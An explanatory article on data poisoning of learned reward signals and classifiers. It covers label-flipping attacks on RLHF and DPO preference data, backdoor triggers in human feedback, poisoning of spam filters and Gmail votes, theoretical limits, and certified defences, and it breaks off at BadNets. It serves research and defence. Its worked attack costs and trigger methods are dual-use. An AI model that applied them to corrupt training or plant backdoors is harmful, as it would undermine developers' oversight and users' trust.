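# Data poisoning of learned values and reward signals

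## Learned rewards and how training data can corrupt them

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training data so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the first poisoning attacks to cybersecurity. Attacks in 2006 targeted programs that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks in 2008 targeted spam classifiers. Poisoning such a system changes what it classifies as spam or as an attack. Many newer systems also learn what to aim for. For example, people rate a chatbot's answers, developers turn the ratings into a score, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. A score of this kind, learned from data or collected from people, is called a learned reward signal. Someone who can alter the ratings can change what the rest of training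 optimises for.

### Values from rules and values from examples

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers. Before chatbots learned from ratings, *Artificial Morality*, by Allen, Smit and Wallach, sorted the field's approaches into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. In a top-down design, as Wallach (2007) describes it in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, the system evaluates actions using a comprehensive ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, the golden rule or Asimov's laws of robotics. In a bottom-up design, engineers build an environment where the system explores, learns and receives rewards for praiseworthy behaviour. Wallach's bottom-up category included simulated evolution and theories of child development. The term "bottom-up" has since narrowed, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) uses it for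 methods that infer people's preferences about values from their behaviour or feedback. These methods draw a system's values from examples and feedback instead of written rules.

Learning values from people's judgements avoids some problems with programming in philosophers' principles. Those principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, as *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) points out. Some would also require a computer to trace consequences without limit. Somebody also has to pick the principles, which the designers of Delphi, a 2021 system that passed moral judgement on everyday situations, wanted to avoid. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes their alternative as learning from examples given by people at large instead of from rules set by moral authorities. Delphi's training used 1.7 million annotations, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of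 Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

The Delphi paper, though, requires the set of examples to be "carefully curated and large enough". *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, makes the same assumption when it defines bottom-up methods as ones that learn from enough correctly labelled data. Poisoned data isn't correctly labelled, and size alone doesn't fix that, since nobody is going to check 1.7 million annotations by hand. Allen and colleagues had already questioned how reliable moral training would be, given how unreliably it works on human children, and their concern applies even when nobody tampers with the data.

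Written rules have an advantage over learned rewards. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* gives two underappreciated reasons for using them: the machine's behaviour is easier to predict, and its decisions are easier to scrutinise. Both matter for security. Tampering is harder to spot in learned preferences than in a written rule, which people can read, because it is spread over many labels that each look like somebody's opinion.

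In practice developers mix the approaches. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, worked from detailed written guidance. But the guidance reached the model only through the examples and rankings that the labellers produced, so a labeller who ignored it would have changed the training without changing the written text.

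### From comparisons to a policy

InstructGPT is a good example of the full process of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors provided the human data. Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which GPT-3 learned to imitate example responses to about 13,000 prompts.

The labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split every ranking into preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, so a contractor who reversed such a ranking would have added 36 mislabelled pairs to the data.

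The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number for any prompt and response. They then trained the policy, the system that answers users, to score well on the reward model. For this they used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model replaces the human labelers at this stage, so whatever it learned from a bad label affects the scores of responses that no person has looked at.

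The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the logarithmic loss, which for one labelled pair is

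loss = −log P(the response labelled better is preferred)

The loss on a label is small when the reward model already gave that label a high probability and large when it did not. In gradient descent, each label pushes on the gap between the two responses' rewards with a strength of one minus the probability the model gave that label, so a label that contradicts a confident model moves it more than one that agrees. If 95 raters chose A and 5 chose B, the fit settles where the model gives A a 95% probability, because 95 pushes of 0.05 toward A then balance 5 pushes of 0.95 toward B.

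During the PPO stage the policy doesn't simply chase the highest score. It maximises

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the policy's probability of giving that response, and π_ref the same probability under the SFT model where training started. The second term is a penalty for drift, and β sets its weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain its purpose: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

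The penalty gives some protection against poison, but it does not distinguish poison from honest feedback, because it measures only distance from the starting policy. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. When β is small, a modest difference in reward between two responses has a large effect on their relative probabilities, whether the difference came from poison or honest feedback.

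Direct preference optimization (DPO) shortens the path. Rafailov and colleagues started from that same formula and ran it backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward can be written in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The drift penalty remains in the formula through π_ref. An attacker's false labels therefore pass through one less stage before reaching the finished system, and the developer has no separate reward model to test before the policy learns from the data.

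For part of training, some newer methods replace preferences with verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this training has no outside preference labels to poison, though the checks can have weaknesses.

### What it costs to reverse a preference

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and the reward model can fit that pair freely. If 60 raters prefer A, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a 0.6 probability of being preferred, which puts the reward gap r_A − r_B at ln(60/40) = 0.41. Flipping 10 of the 60 labels favoring A brings the gap to zero, and flipping 11 reverses its sign, since only 49 labels then favor A. If 95 raters prefer A, the gap starts at ln(95/5) = 2.94, and reversing it takes 46 flips.

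An attacker needs the fewest false votes to overturn values on which honest people disagree. Changing how blunt an assistant is about a bad diagnosis takes far fewer than changing whether it helps someone build a bomb. Attacks on these disputed values are also the hardest to detect. Eleven extra votes for a response that 40 honest people already liked would barely stand out, while 46 votes for a response that only five honest people liked would look strange to anyone who checked.

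Reversing the sign does not by itself make the policy strongly favour B. Suppose the SFT model was equally likely to give A or B, and β is 0.1. With honest labels, the best policy is about 58 times as likely to give A as B. After 11 flips, it is about one and a half times as likely to give B as A. To make the policy favour B as strongly as it favoured A, an attacker has to flip 20 labels, leaving 40 for A and 60 for B. Flipping the labels of a fifth of the raters therefore reverses a near-certain behaviour, because that behaviour rested on a majority of only 60 to 40.

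Real data contains honest disagreement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had divided its raters in the same proportion, the split would be about 84 to 16, and reversing the majority would take 35 flipped labels in every hundred. But comparisons surely vary, and many could be close to even with the same average agreement.

Most datasets are messier than this example. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) used Anthropic preference data in which a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two responses, so no pair has a majority label. Training the reward model combines the annotators' judgments, because the model scores responses by features that many pairs share.

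Pooling labels across similar pairs helps both the defender and the attacker. Honest labels on those pairs all support the honest order, so an attacker may have to outweigh many more than 100 of them. But the attacker can also choose which labels to flip. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) worked out how to minimise the number of flips when the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features. The labels affect such a model only through one total per feature. Many different labellings give the same totals, and therefore the same rewards, so an attacker can search for the one that needs the fewest flips. This reduces the number of flips most when there are few features and many comparisons, which is usual with language models. The proof idealises slightly by letting the attacker shift the probability of each label instead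 of flipping whole labels.

Flips also differ in how much damage they can do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, rely on a property of DPO with log-linear policies, in which a response's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Swapping the winner and loser of a pair shifts that pair's contribution to the gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, and this shift stays constant throughout training. Anyone with the dataset can therefore rank the comparisons by potential damage before training begins, which helps defenders as much as attackers.

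### What attackers want and what they can reach

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classifies attackers by goal, knowledge and capability. The crudest goal is to make a system do worse on everything, which is hard because the whole model has to change. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) examines how an attacker who controls 1% of the training data could raise the error rate by about ten percentage points. It notes that attacks on a chosen part of a model's predictions require less control of the data.

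A narrower attack on a learned reward usually aims to promote or demote particular outcomes. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who wants to raise or lower the scores of outcomes such as a recommended product or a certain response to a prompt. The attacker has reason to leave everything else unchanged, since a visibly broken system is more likely to be inspected.

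A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd word. The attacker has to get the trigger into the input later, which is why NIST lists backdoors as the only attacks that need control of data both in training and in use. The advantage for the attacker is that honest raters have labelled practically no prompts containing the trigger, so hardly any labels contradict the attacker's. The attacker still has to overcome what the reward model learned from ordinary prompts.

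What an attacker can do also depends on which part of the data is within reach:

| Control over | Who might have it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A paid annotator, or someone with fake or hijacked accounts | The prompts and responses |
| Prompts and labels | An annotator who also writes the prompts | The responses, which a model generates |
| Responses | A writer of SFT examples, or a contributor of whole preference pairs | Other people's examples |
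| Votes | A user of a product with a feedback button | How the developer weights and filters votes |
| Numeric rewards | Someone who can tamper with the score on its way to the learner | The learning algorithm |

Kusaka and colleagues consider an annotator who controls only the labels to be arguably the most realistic case. Rando and Tramèr's annotator also controls the prompts, and so can insert a trigger. An attacker who controls numeric rewards can choose how large each change is, whereas a preference label has only two possible values. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes a label's effect on the final policy as less direct and harder to predict than a numeric reward's.

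The attacker's access is limited in every row of the table. Wu and colleagues cap the number of labels their attacker may flip, reasoning that fake accounts, infected devices and bribes all cost something. Attackers also differ in what they know. Researchers often assume a white-box attacker, who knows the training data and the model's design, to find the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of either, and real attackers are probably somewhere in between.

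### Noise, jailbreaks and reward hacking

Problems other than poisoning can make a trained system misbehave in similar ways. Honest label noise comes from carelessness and real differences of opinion, and it mostly weakens the measured preference without reversing it. If each of the 100 raters in the 60–40 example had an 11% chance of pressing the wrong button, the expected split would be about 58 to 42 and the gap would shrink from 0.41 to 0.31, with A still ahead, whereas 11 flips that all go against A would put B ahead. Honest noise and poisoning are hard to tell apart from the labels alone, since preferences have no correct answer to check against, and Wu and colleagues argue that even manual screening cannot reliably pick out the poisoned labels. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a finished model's safety training. It doesn't change the model, and the attacker has to find a prompt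 that works, whereas a backdoor is already in the model when it ships and responds to a trigger the attacker chose in advance. Reward hacking needs no attacker, because the policy itself finds responses that score well on an honestly trained reward model but that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues used the drift penalty to limit this. A poisoned reward model can also produce a policy with high scores and bad answers, but in that case the attacker intended the bad answers to score well.

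## Spam filters poisoned by their own users

Spam filters faced poisoned training data years before chatbots did. A filter learns from mail that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and spammers write much of that mail. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that retrains its filter every week or so on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker could write anything in the body of an email but could not choose its label, so every attack email entered the training set correctly labelled as spam.

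### Poison with the right labels

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Leaving out a smoothing step that matters for very rare words, the score is

score(w) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "quarterly" appears in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message. Its score is 0.05, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. If an attacker then sends 101 emails containing "quarterly" and the users mark them as spam, the score rises to 0.83. Common words move much less. A word in 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages only goes from 0.09 to 0.16.

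SpamBayes picks the words in a message with the most extreme scores, up to 150 of them, and combines those scores into one for the whole message. It labels the message spam if that score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or lower, and "unsure" otherwise. Nelson and colleagues count a legitimate message marked unsure as nearly as bad as one marked spam, since the user may have to go looking for it.

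Their dictionary attack puts as many ordinary words as possible into each email. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The researchers added these emails to training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misfile 36% of legitimate mail. It did more damage than the dictionary version because it included common slang and misspellings. The spammer benefits when the user gives up and turns the filter off.

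Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages it classified as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Nobody in the SpamBayes experiment mislabelled anything, so checking the labels would not have found the poison. But the 1% figure understates how much text the attack needed. When the Usenet attack emails made up 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the honest mail, or about 86% of the training text. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) used attack emails of ordinary length in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, against a similar filter trained on about 16,000 honest messages. Its accuracy began to drop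 rapidly only after about 20,000 attack emails. A limit on the length of training emails would probably have forced the 2008 attacker to send far more of them.

### Hiding one chosen message

Nelson and colleagues also designed a focused attack, which hides one message and mostly doesn't affect the rest of the inbox. Users are less likely to notice this than the loss of a third of their mail. In their example, a contractor who doesn't want a customer to see competing bids sends the customer spam that mentions the competitors' names, products and employees. Once the filter has trained on this spam, a real bid containing those words looks like spam.

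The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and gave the attacker a fixed probability of correctly guessing each word in a target. The unpoisoned inbox held 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so the exact poison rate is unclear. Partial guesses work because the scores of guessed words rise a lot, while the scores of missed words fall only slightly.

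Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, tried the same thing on election mail. Helios, an online voting system, emails each voter a link and a password, and a voter who never sees that email can't vote. The researchers attacked Bogofilter, which has the same underlying learning algorithm as SpamBayes according to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019). Their attack emails alternated words from Helios's templates with typical spam words. In some cases, fewer than 50 of these emails pushed genuine Helios emails over the filter's 99% threshold for spam. The researchers assumed that the victim marks every attack email as spam, but Bogofilter can also train on its own classifications, and with that option on, the victim doesn't have to do anything. They did not test the attack on Gmail, because many people share its filter and the test could have affected real elections that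 use Helios.

### Two defences and what they missed

Nelson and colleagues' first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter trains on it. The defender trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email, then compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. After five rounds with different samples, the defender discards the email if it made the filter clearly worse. The training set needs to be small because the effect of one email among 10,000 would be very hard to measure.

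RONI caught every dictionary attack email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. Adding an attack email reduced the number of correctly filed legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A simple cut-off could therefore separate the two, but the experiment was small, and an attacker who knew the cut-off could try to stay under it with shorter word lists.

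RONI failed against the focused attack. The attack affects only one message, which hasn't arrived yet, so the defender may see no damage when testing the filter on other mail.

RONI also needs mail that the defender can trust. Miller and colleagues point out that it assumes enough labelled mail for a separate test set and a filter already trained on clean data. If the first training set was poisoned, the defender would have to search an enormous number of ways to split the spam into honest and malicious parts. Their own defence fits two word models to the spam instead of one. The second model starts out resembling legitimate mail, so it attracts the attack emails, and the defender discards that model. When the attack came during retraining, accuracy stayed around 90% even with 100,000 attack emails. When the poison was present from the start, the method did much better than a standard filter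 against strong attacks, but no better against weak ones. The defence still relies on clean legitimate mail to recognise the attack, and Miller and colleagues leave attacks that poison both kinds of mail to future work.

The second defence in the 2008 paper adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still rank above legitimate mail even when the old thresholds no longer separate them. The defender trains a filter on half of the mail, scores the other half, and uses those scores to set new thresholds. Under dictionary attacks, the adjusted filter never filed legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages, which leaves the user to sort mail by hand. Nelson and colleagues tested this defence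 only on dictionary attacks. It would probably do little against a focused attack, which raises one message's score relative to all the others.

### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

An attacker who can also choose labels has more options. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added an attack that gets spam delivered to the inbox. Their earlier paper had noted that such attacks could be more powerful if the filter trained on attack emails as legitimate mail, and webmail services have a button that lets users label email as legitimate.

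*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google used clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons in Gmail's early years. The clicks helped set a reputation score for each sender, and Gmail immediately labelled mail from the worst senders as spam. The system that learned filtering rules also relied heavily on the clicks. Many users clicked rarely or never, so a group of accounts that clicked all the time could have influence far out of proportion to its size.

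In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found bots using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes let a spammer's addresses send mail for longer before the filter blocked them. By grouping accounts, the researchers identified 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

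Gmail faced the same kind of attack a few years later. In the overview *Attacks against machine learning*, Google security researcher Bursztein (2018) reports at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Some of the most advanced spammer groups were reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein gives no figures for the number of false reports or the damage, so the case is much better evidence that attackers try this than of how well it works.

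Bursztein recommends three countermeasures. Developers should sample training data so that a few users or internet addresses can't supply much of it, for example by capping each user's examples or by giving less weight to each further report. They should compare every new classifier with the previous one before relying on it, perhaps by running both on the same traffic and looking at where they disagree. And they should build a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that a new classifier must label correctly before it launches.

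I would expect each of these to stop a careless attacker, and each has a gap.

A cap on each user does little against someone with a million hijacked accounts, and Bursztein notes that such limits have helped create a black market in accounts. Comparing each classifier with the previous one reveals sudden changes, but an attacker can shift the filter a little at each retraining. The golden dataset has the same weakness as RONI, because it only reveals damage to the kinds of mail it contains.

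Hotmail made false votes harder by choosing the voters. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) report that it asked more than 100,000 people a day to label one of their own messages as spam or good. Nobody could volunteer. According to ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules*, Hotmail sent invitations at random to accounts at least six months old. An attacker with 1% of the eligible accounts would get about 1% of the invitations, though probably a larger share of the votes, because bots can accept every invitation. With a report button, by contrast, an attacker decides how often to vote and on which messages. The thumbs-up buttons that help train some chatbots have the same weakness.

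### Reports against legitimate content

People also use reports to attack content they dislike. Bursztein describes a group of 4chan forum users who left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down the CNN app in Google's and Apple's app stores. He also describes a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. Even a few complaints can hurt a legitimate bulk sender. Suped (2025), an email vendor, says that a complaint rate above 0.1% already hurts delivery to Gmail inboxes and that 0.3% (30 complaints for a newsletter that reaches 10,000 Gmail inboxes) hurts it more.

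Random false reports may do little to a modern filter. *SpamDam* (2024) tested a text-message spam detector that learns from reports on social networks. In the test, an attacker reported harmless messages as spam without knowing how the detector worked. At poisoning rates the paper considers practical, the share of spam the detector caught fell by at most 1.6%, and false alarms hardly changed. However, the attacker wasn't trying to block any particular sender.

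Bursztein advises against linking reports directly to penalties. A provider should first check whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. It also shouldn't assume that whoever benefits from fake votes paid for them, since attackers sometimes buy fake likes for innocent people, either to get those people punished or to hide their own activity.

### Whether a learned value has a right answer

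Recipients can usually tell whether a message is spam, and email providers can collect mail whose labels they trust. RONI and the golden dataset depend on both advantages.

Even spam has unclear cases. Taylor and colleagues say Google defines spam as anything the user doesn't want, and some users want bulk mail that others don't. *Shades of Gray* cites a 2010 survey in which 57% of the people who had accessed spam said they did so intentionally, because they weren't sure it was spam. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the filter has to classify bulk mail separately for each user. This would also limit poisoning, because a false vote would train only the voter's own filter. Developers can't personalize every value in a chatbot this way, because some of its answers affect people other than the user.

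Some values are about as clear as spam. To test whether an assistant refuses to help build a bomb, a developer can collect such requests and block the launch of any model that fails on them. Disputed values are much harder to test. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings on value-laden questions don't express a stable opinion. Some people answer only because the task requires it, and others form a view on the spot that different wording might have changed. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If a developer built a golden dataset from these ratings, the answers it treated as correct would depend on which raters were kept.

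Better raters would not remove all disagreement, because people with stable opinions also disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that attributes disagreement among raters to ambiguity, interpretation and differing values instead of error. If a developer used RONI on such a question, it would discard an honest minority's labels as well as an attacker's, because both pull the reward model away from the trusted examples. The people who chose those examples would then be deciding the value, and the crowd would only fill in what they left open. That may be acceptable, but it is close to the written rules that learning from people was supposed to replace. If the developer lets the ratings decide instead, there is no trusted answer to test against on closely divided questions, where an attacker needs the fewest false votes to change the result.

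## Classic results on how much damage a few bad examples can do

An attacker who controlled 1% of the training emails for the spam filter SpamBayes could make it misfile 36% of legitimate mail, but that figure depends on how that filter scores words. Theorists had worked out long before how much damage a small share of bad examples can do to any learner. Later experiments on images and text measured the damage from attacks on real learners.

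### A limit on every learner

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, published in 1993, asked how much bad data a learner can tolerate if it assumes nothing about the errors. In their model, an unknown rule gives every input a correct label, yes or no. The learner sees labelled examples and has to find a rule whose error rate on new inputs from the same source is below a target ε. Each time it asks for an example, there is a fixed chance η that an attacker supplies one instead, with any input and any label. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once

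η ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For ε = 1%, the limit is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%, so guaranteeing 99% accuracy requires keeping malicious examples below roughly 1% of the data.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a simpler version of the proof. Suppose there are only two inputs, a common one that makes up 99% of honest data and a rare one that makes up 1%. Two candidate rules agree about the common input and disagree about the rare one. The attacker always submits the rare input with the wrong label. Out of 10,000 examples, about 99 come from the attacker, and about 99 of the other 9,901 show the rare input with its correct label. The learner sees about 99 yes labels and 99 no labels for the rare input, whichever rule is true. Either answer is wrong under one of the two rules, which gives an error rate of 1%. The argument also works for an attacker with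 a larger share, who can submit honest examples with the surplus.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because the labels on the rare input would still split evenly in a million examples. The best error for a learner that gives one fixed answer per input is about η/(1 − η), which is the Kearns–Li limit solved for the error. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) proved that a learner that may answer at random can halve this error with a reasonable amount of data. In the two-input example, a learner that tosses a coin on the rare input gets that input wrong half the time, so its overall error rate is 0.5%. Against learners that may answer at random, the attacker needs about 1.96% of the data to rule out a guarantee of 1% error.

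It also matters a lot whether chance or the attacker picks which examples are corrupted. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the attack "malicious noise" when chance picks them, as in the Kearns–Li model, and "nasty noise" when the attacker does.

An attacker who flips labels needs far fewer flips to do damage if they can choose which examples to corrupt. Diochnos shows that if the attacker can change only the labels of randomly selected examples, a learner with enough data can tolerate any share of such examples below one half. Even if the attacker flips all of those labels, most labels for every kind of input remain correct. But an attacker who chooses the examples can target kinds of input that together make up 1% of the data and flip just over half of their labels. This changes little more than 0.5% of all labels, yet causes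 an error rate of at least 1% in a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes.

### One bad image in a hundred

The Kearns–Li proof uses data arranged to suit the attacker. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, instead looked for the most harmful example to add to a real dataset of handwritten digits. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary and tries to leave a wide margin on both sides. Its training penalises each example by the hinge loss

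max(0, 1 − y f(x))

where f(x) is the model's score for the input x and y is the label, +1 or −1. An example well on the correct side costs nothing. On the wrong side, the cost grows with distance from the boundary.

The attack is an optimisation problem with two levels:

- Outer level: choose the poisoned point that gives the trained model the highest loss on a separate set of honest examples.
- Inner level: the trained model is the one with the lowest training loss on the original data plus that point.

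The inner level is the defender's ordinary training, and the attacker has to predict its result for each point they consider. Retraining for every possible image would take far too long. Biggio and colleagues used the fact that a small change to the added point changes the trained SVM smoothly, as long as the same training examples determine the boundary. This let them calculate which small change to the image would raise the loss fastest. They started from a real image with its label flipped, then repeatedly made that change and updated the SVM until the loss stopped rising.

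The experiments tested the attack on three pairs of digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 training images for each pair. A single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The poisoned images looked like blurred mixtures of the two digits. For example, the bottom of a 7 labelled as a 1 had straightened to look more like a 1. Optimising the image did much more damage than flipping a random label.

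Poisoning 1% of the data raised the error by at least ten percentage points here, although the best learner in the Kearns–Li model would lose only about one. The hinge loss is probably part of the reason, because it lets one example far on the wrong side of the boundary outweigh several ordinary mistakes. A learner that counted mistakes would avoid this, but finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is often computationally infeasible.

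The tiny training set probably matters even more. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise early evaluations for using very small datasets. They tested four newer attacks on larger datasets, with a poison rate of 3% and no defence. The best attack raised an SVM's error by less than four percentage points on the digits 1 and 7, about nine on photographs of dogs and fish, and more than 30 on the Enron emails.

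Biggio and colleagues also assumed a strong attacker, who knew the training data and chose the label of the poisoned image. They suggest that similar data could replace the training data, but they call the need to control the label an important practical limitation, since a spammer can't decide how users will label an email.

Attacks of this kind have done less damage to neural networks. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) dates the first such attack on a neural network to 2017. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) cite a 2022 attack that used 3% poisoned data and lowered accuracy by 1.11 percentage points on a small digit recogniser and by 5.54 points on a larger image classifier. They built a stronger attack, but lowering a neural network's overall accuracy still takes a lot of poisoned data.

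### Putting a ceiling on the damage

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one, so Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to calculate the most damage that any attack could do to a given defence. Their defender removes outliers and then trains a classifier, such as an SVM, on the remaining data. One filter drops examples that are too far from the average of their class. Another measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages. An attacker gains nothing from adding poison outside the region that both filters permit.

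The ceiling comes from a short argument. Let p be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any model θ,

worst loss on clean data ≤ (average loss of θ on clean data) + p × (largest loss of θ on any permitted point)

The right-hand side is the highest total loss θ could have on the clean and poisoned data. Training minimizes total loss on the actual data, so the trained model's total loss is no higher than θ's. Its loss on the clean examples alone is no higher than its total, because no example has a negative loss. This bound holds for any θ, so the defender can search for the θ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any permitted point. Then an attacker who adds 30% poison can't push the trained model's average clean loss above 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11.

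The certificate assumes that loss on new data is close to loss on the clean training data, and that the filter doesn't remove enough clean examples to change the model much. The search also produces a candidate attack, which shows how far the ceiling is above the damage an attacker can do.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an idealised filter that knew the true class averages:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features per example | Poison rate | Error before | Highest error found |
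|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 30% | 1% | 4% |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30% | 1% | 4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3% | 12% | 23% |

For the two image datasets, the certified upper bounds on the error rate were only 7% and 10%, even though nearly a quarter of the combined data was poison. Results were much worse for the film reviews, with a tenth of the poison. The reviews have a feature for each of nearly 90,000 words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, and the two classes lie close together. An attacker can combine irrelevant words in many ways without leaving the permitted region. Suya and colleagues later also found, in theory and across more datasets, that linear classifiers resist poisoning when the classes are far apart, each class varies little and the permitted region is small.

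A real defender has to estimate the true averages from data that may contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues gave the filter only estimated averages, 30% poison raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. Their attack put nearly all its poison in one place, which moved a class average and tilted the filter until the poison counted as normal. At poison rates up to 5%, they could still certify both datasets. The calculation needs clean data, so they recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

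The same researchers then attacked five common kinds of outlier filter in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. With 3% poison, they raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. Outlier filters are good at finding unrelated errors, but an attacker can coordinate the bad examples. The researchers put many poisoned examples close together, so filters that looked for isolated points missed them. Discarding examples that the trained model fits badly didn't work either, because the researchers chose poison that the corrupted model would fit well.

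Certificates have improved since then. The 2017 method doesn't cover neural networks because its argument requires training to reach the lowest possible loss, and a neural network's training can get stuck at a worse solution. Later methods cover neural networks but use approximations, so they can fail to certify a model that is safe. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general framework that avoids this problem for standard, unmodified training. The computation required may still limit exact methods to small models. In 2017, the film review dataset was already too large for the integer solver that Steinhardt and colleagues used to build attacks.

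### Backdoors that pass the tests

The attacks above all raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, so a developer with clean test data can at least see that something is wrong. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors that leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. They imagined a customer who pays another company to train a neural network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it does well on the customer's own test images. The attacker could change any part of the training, but the researchers mostly just poisoned the data.

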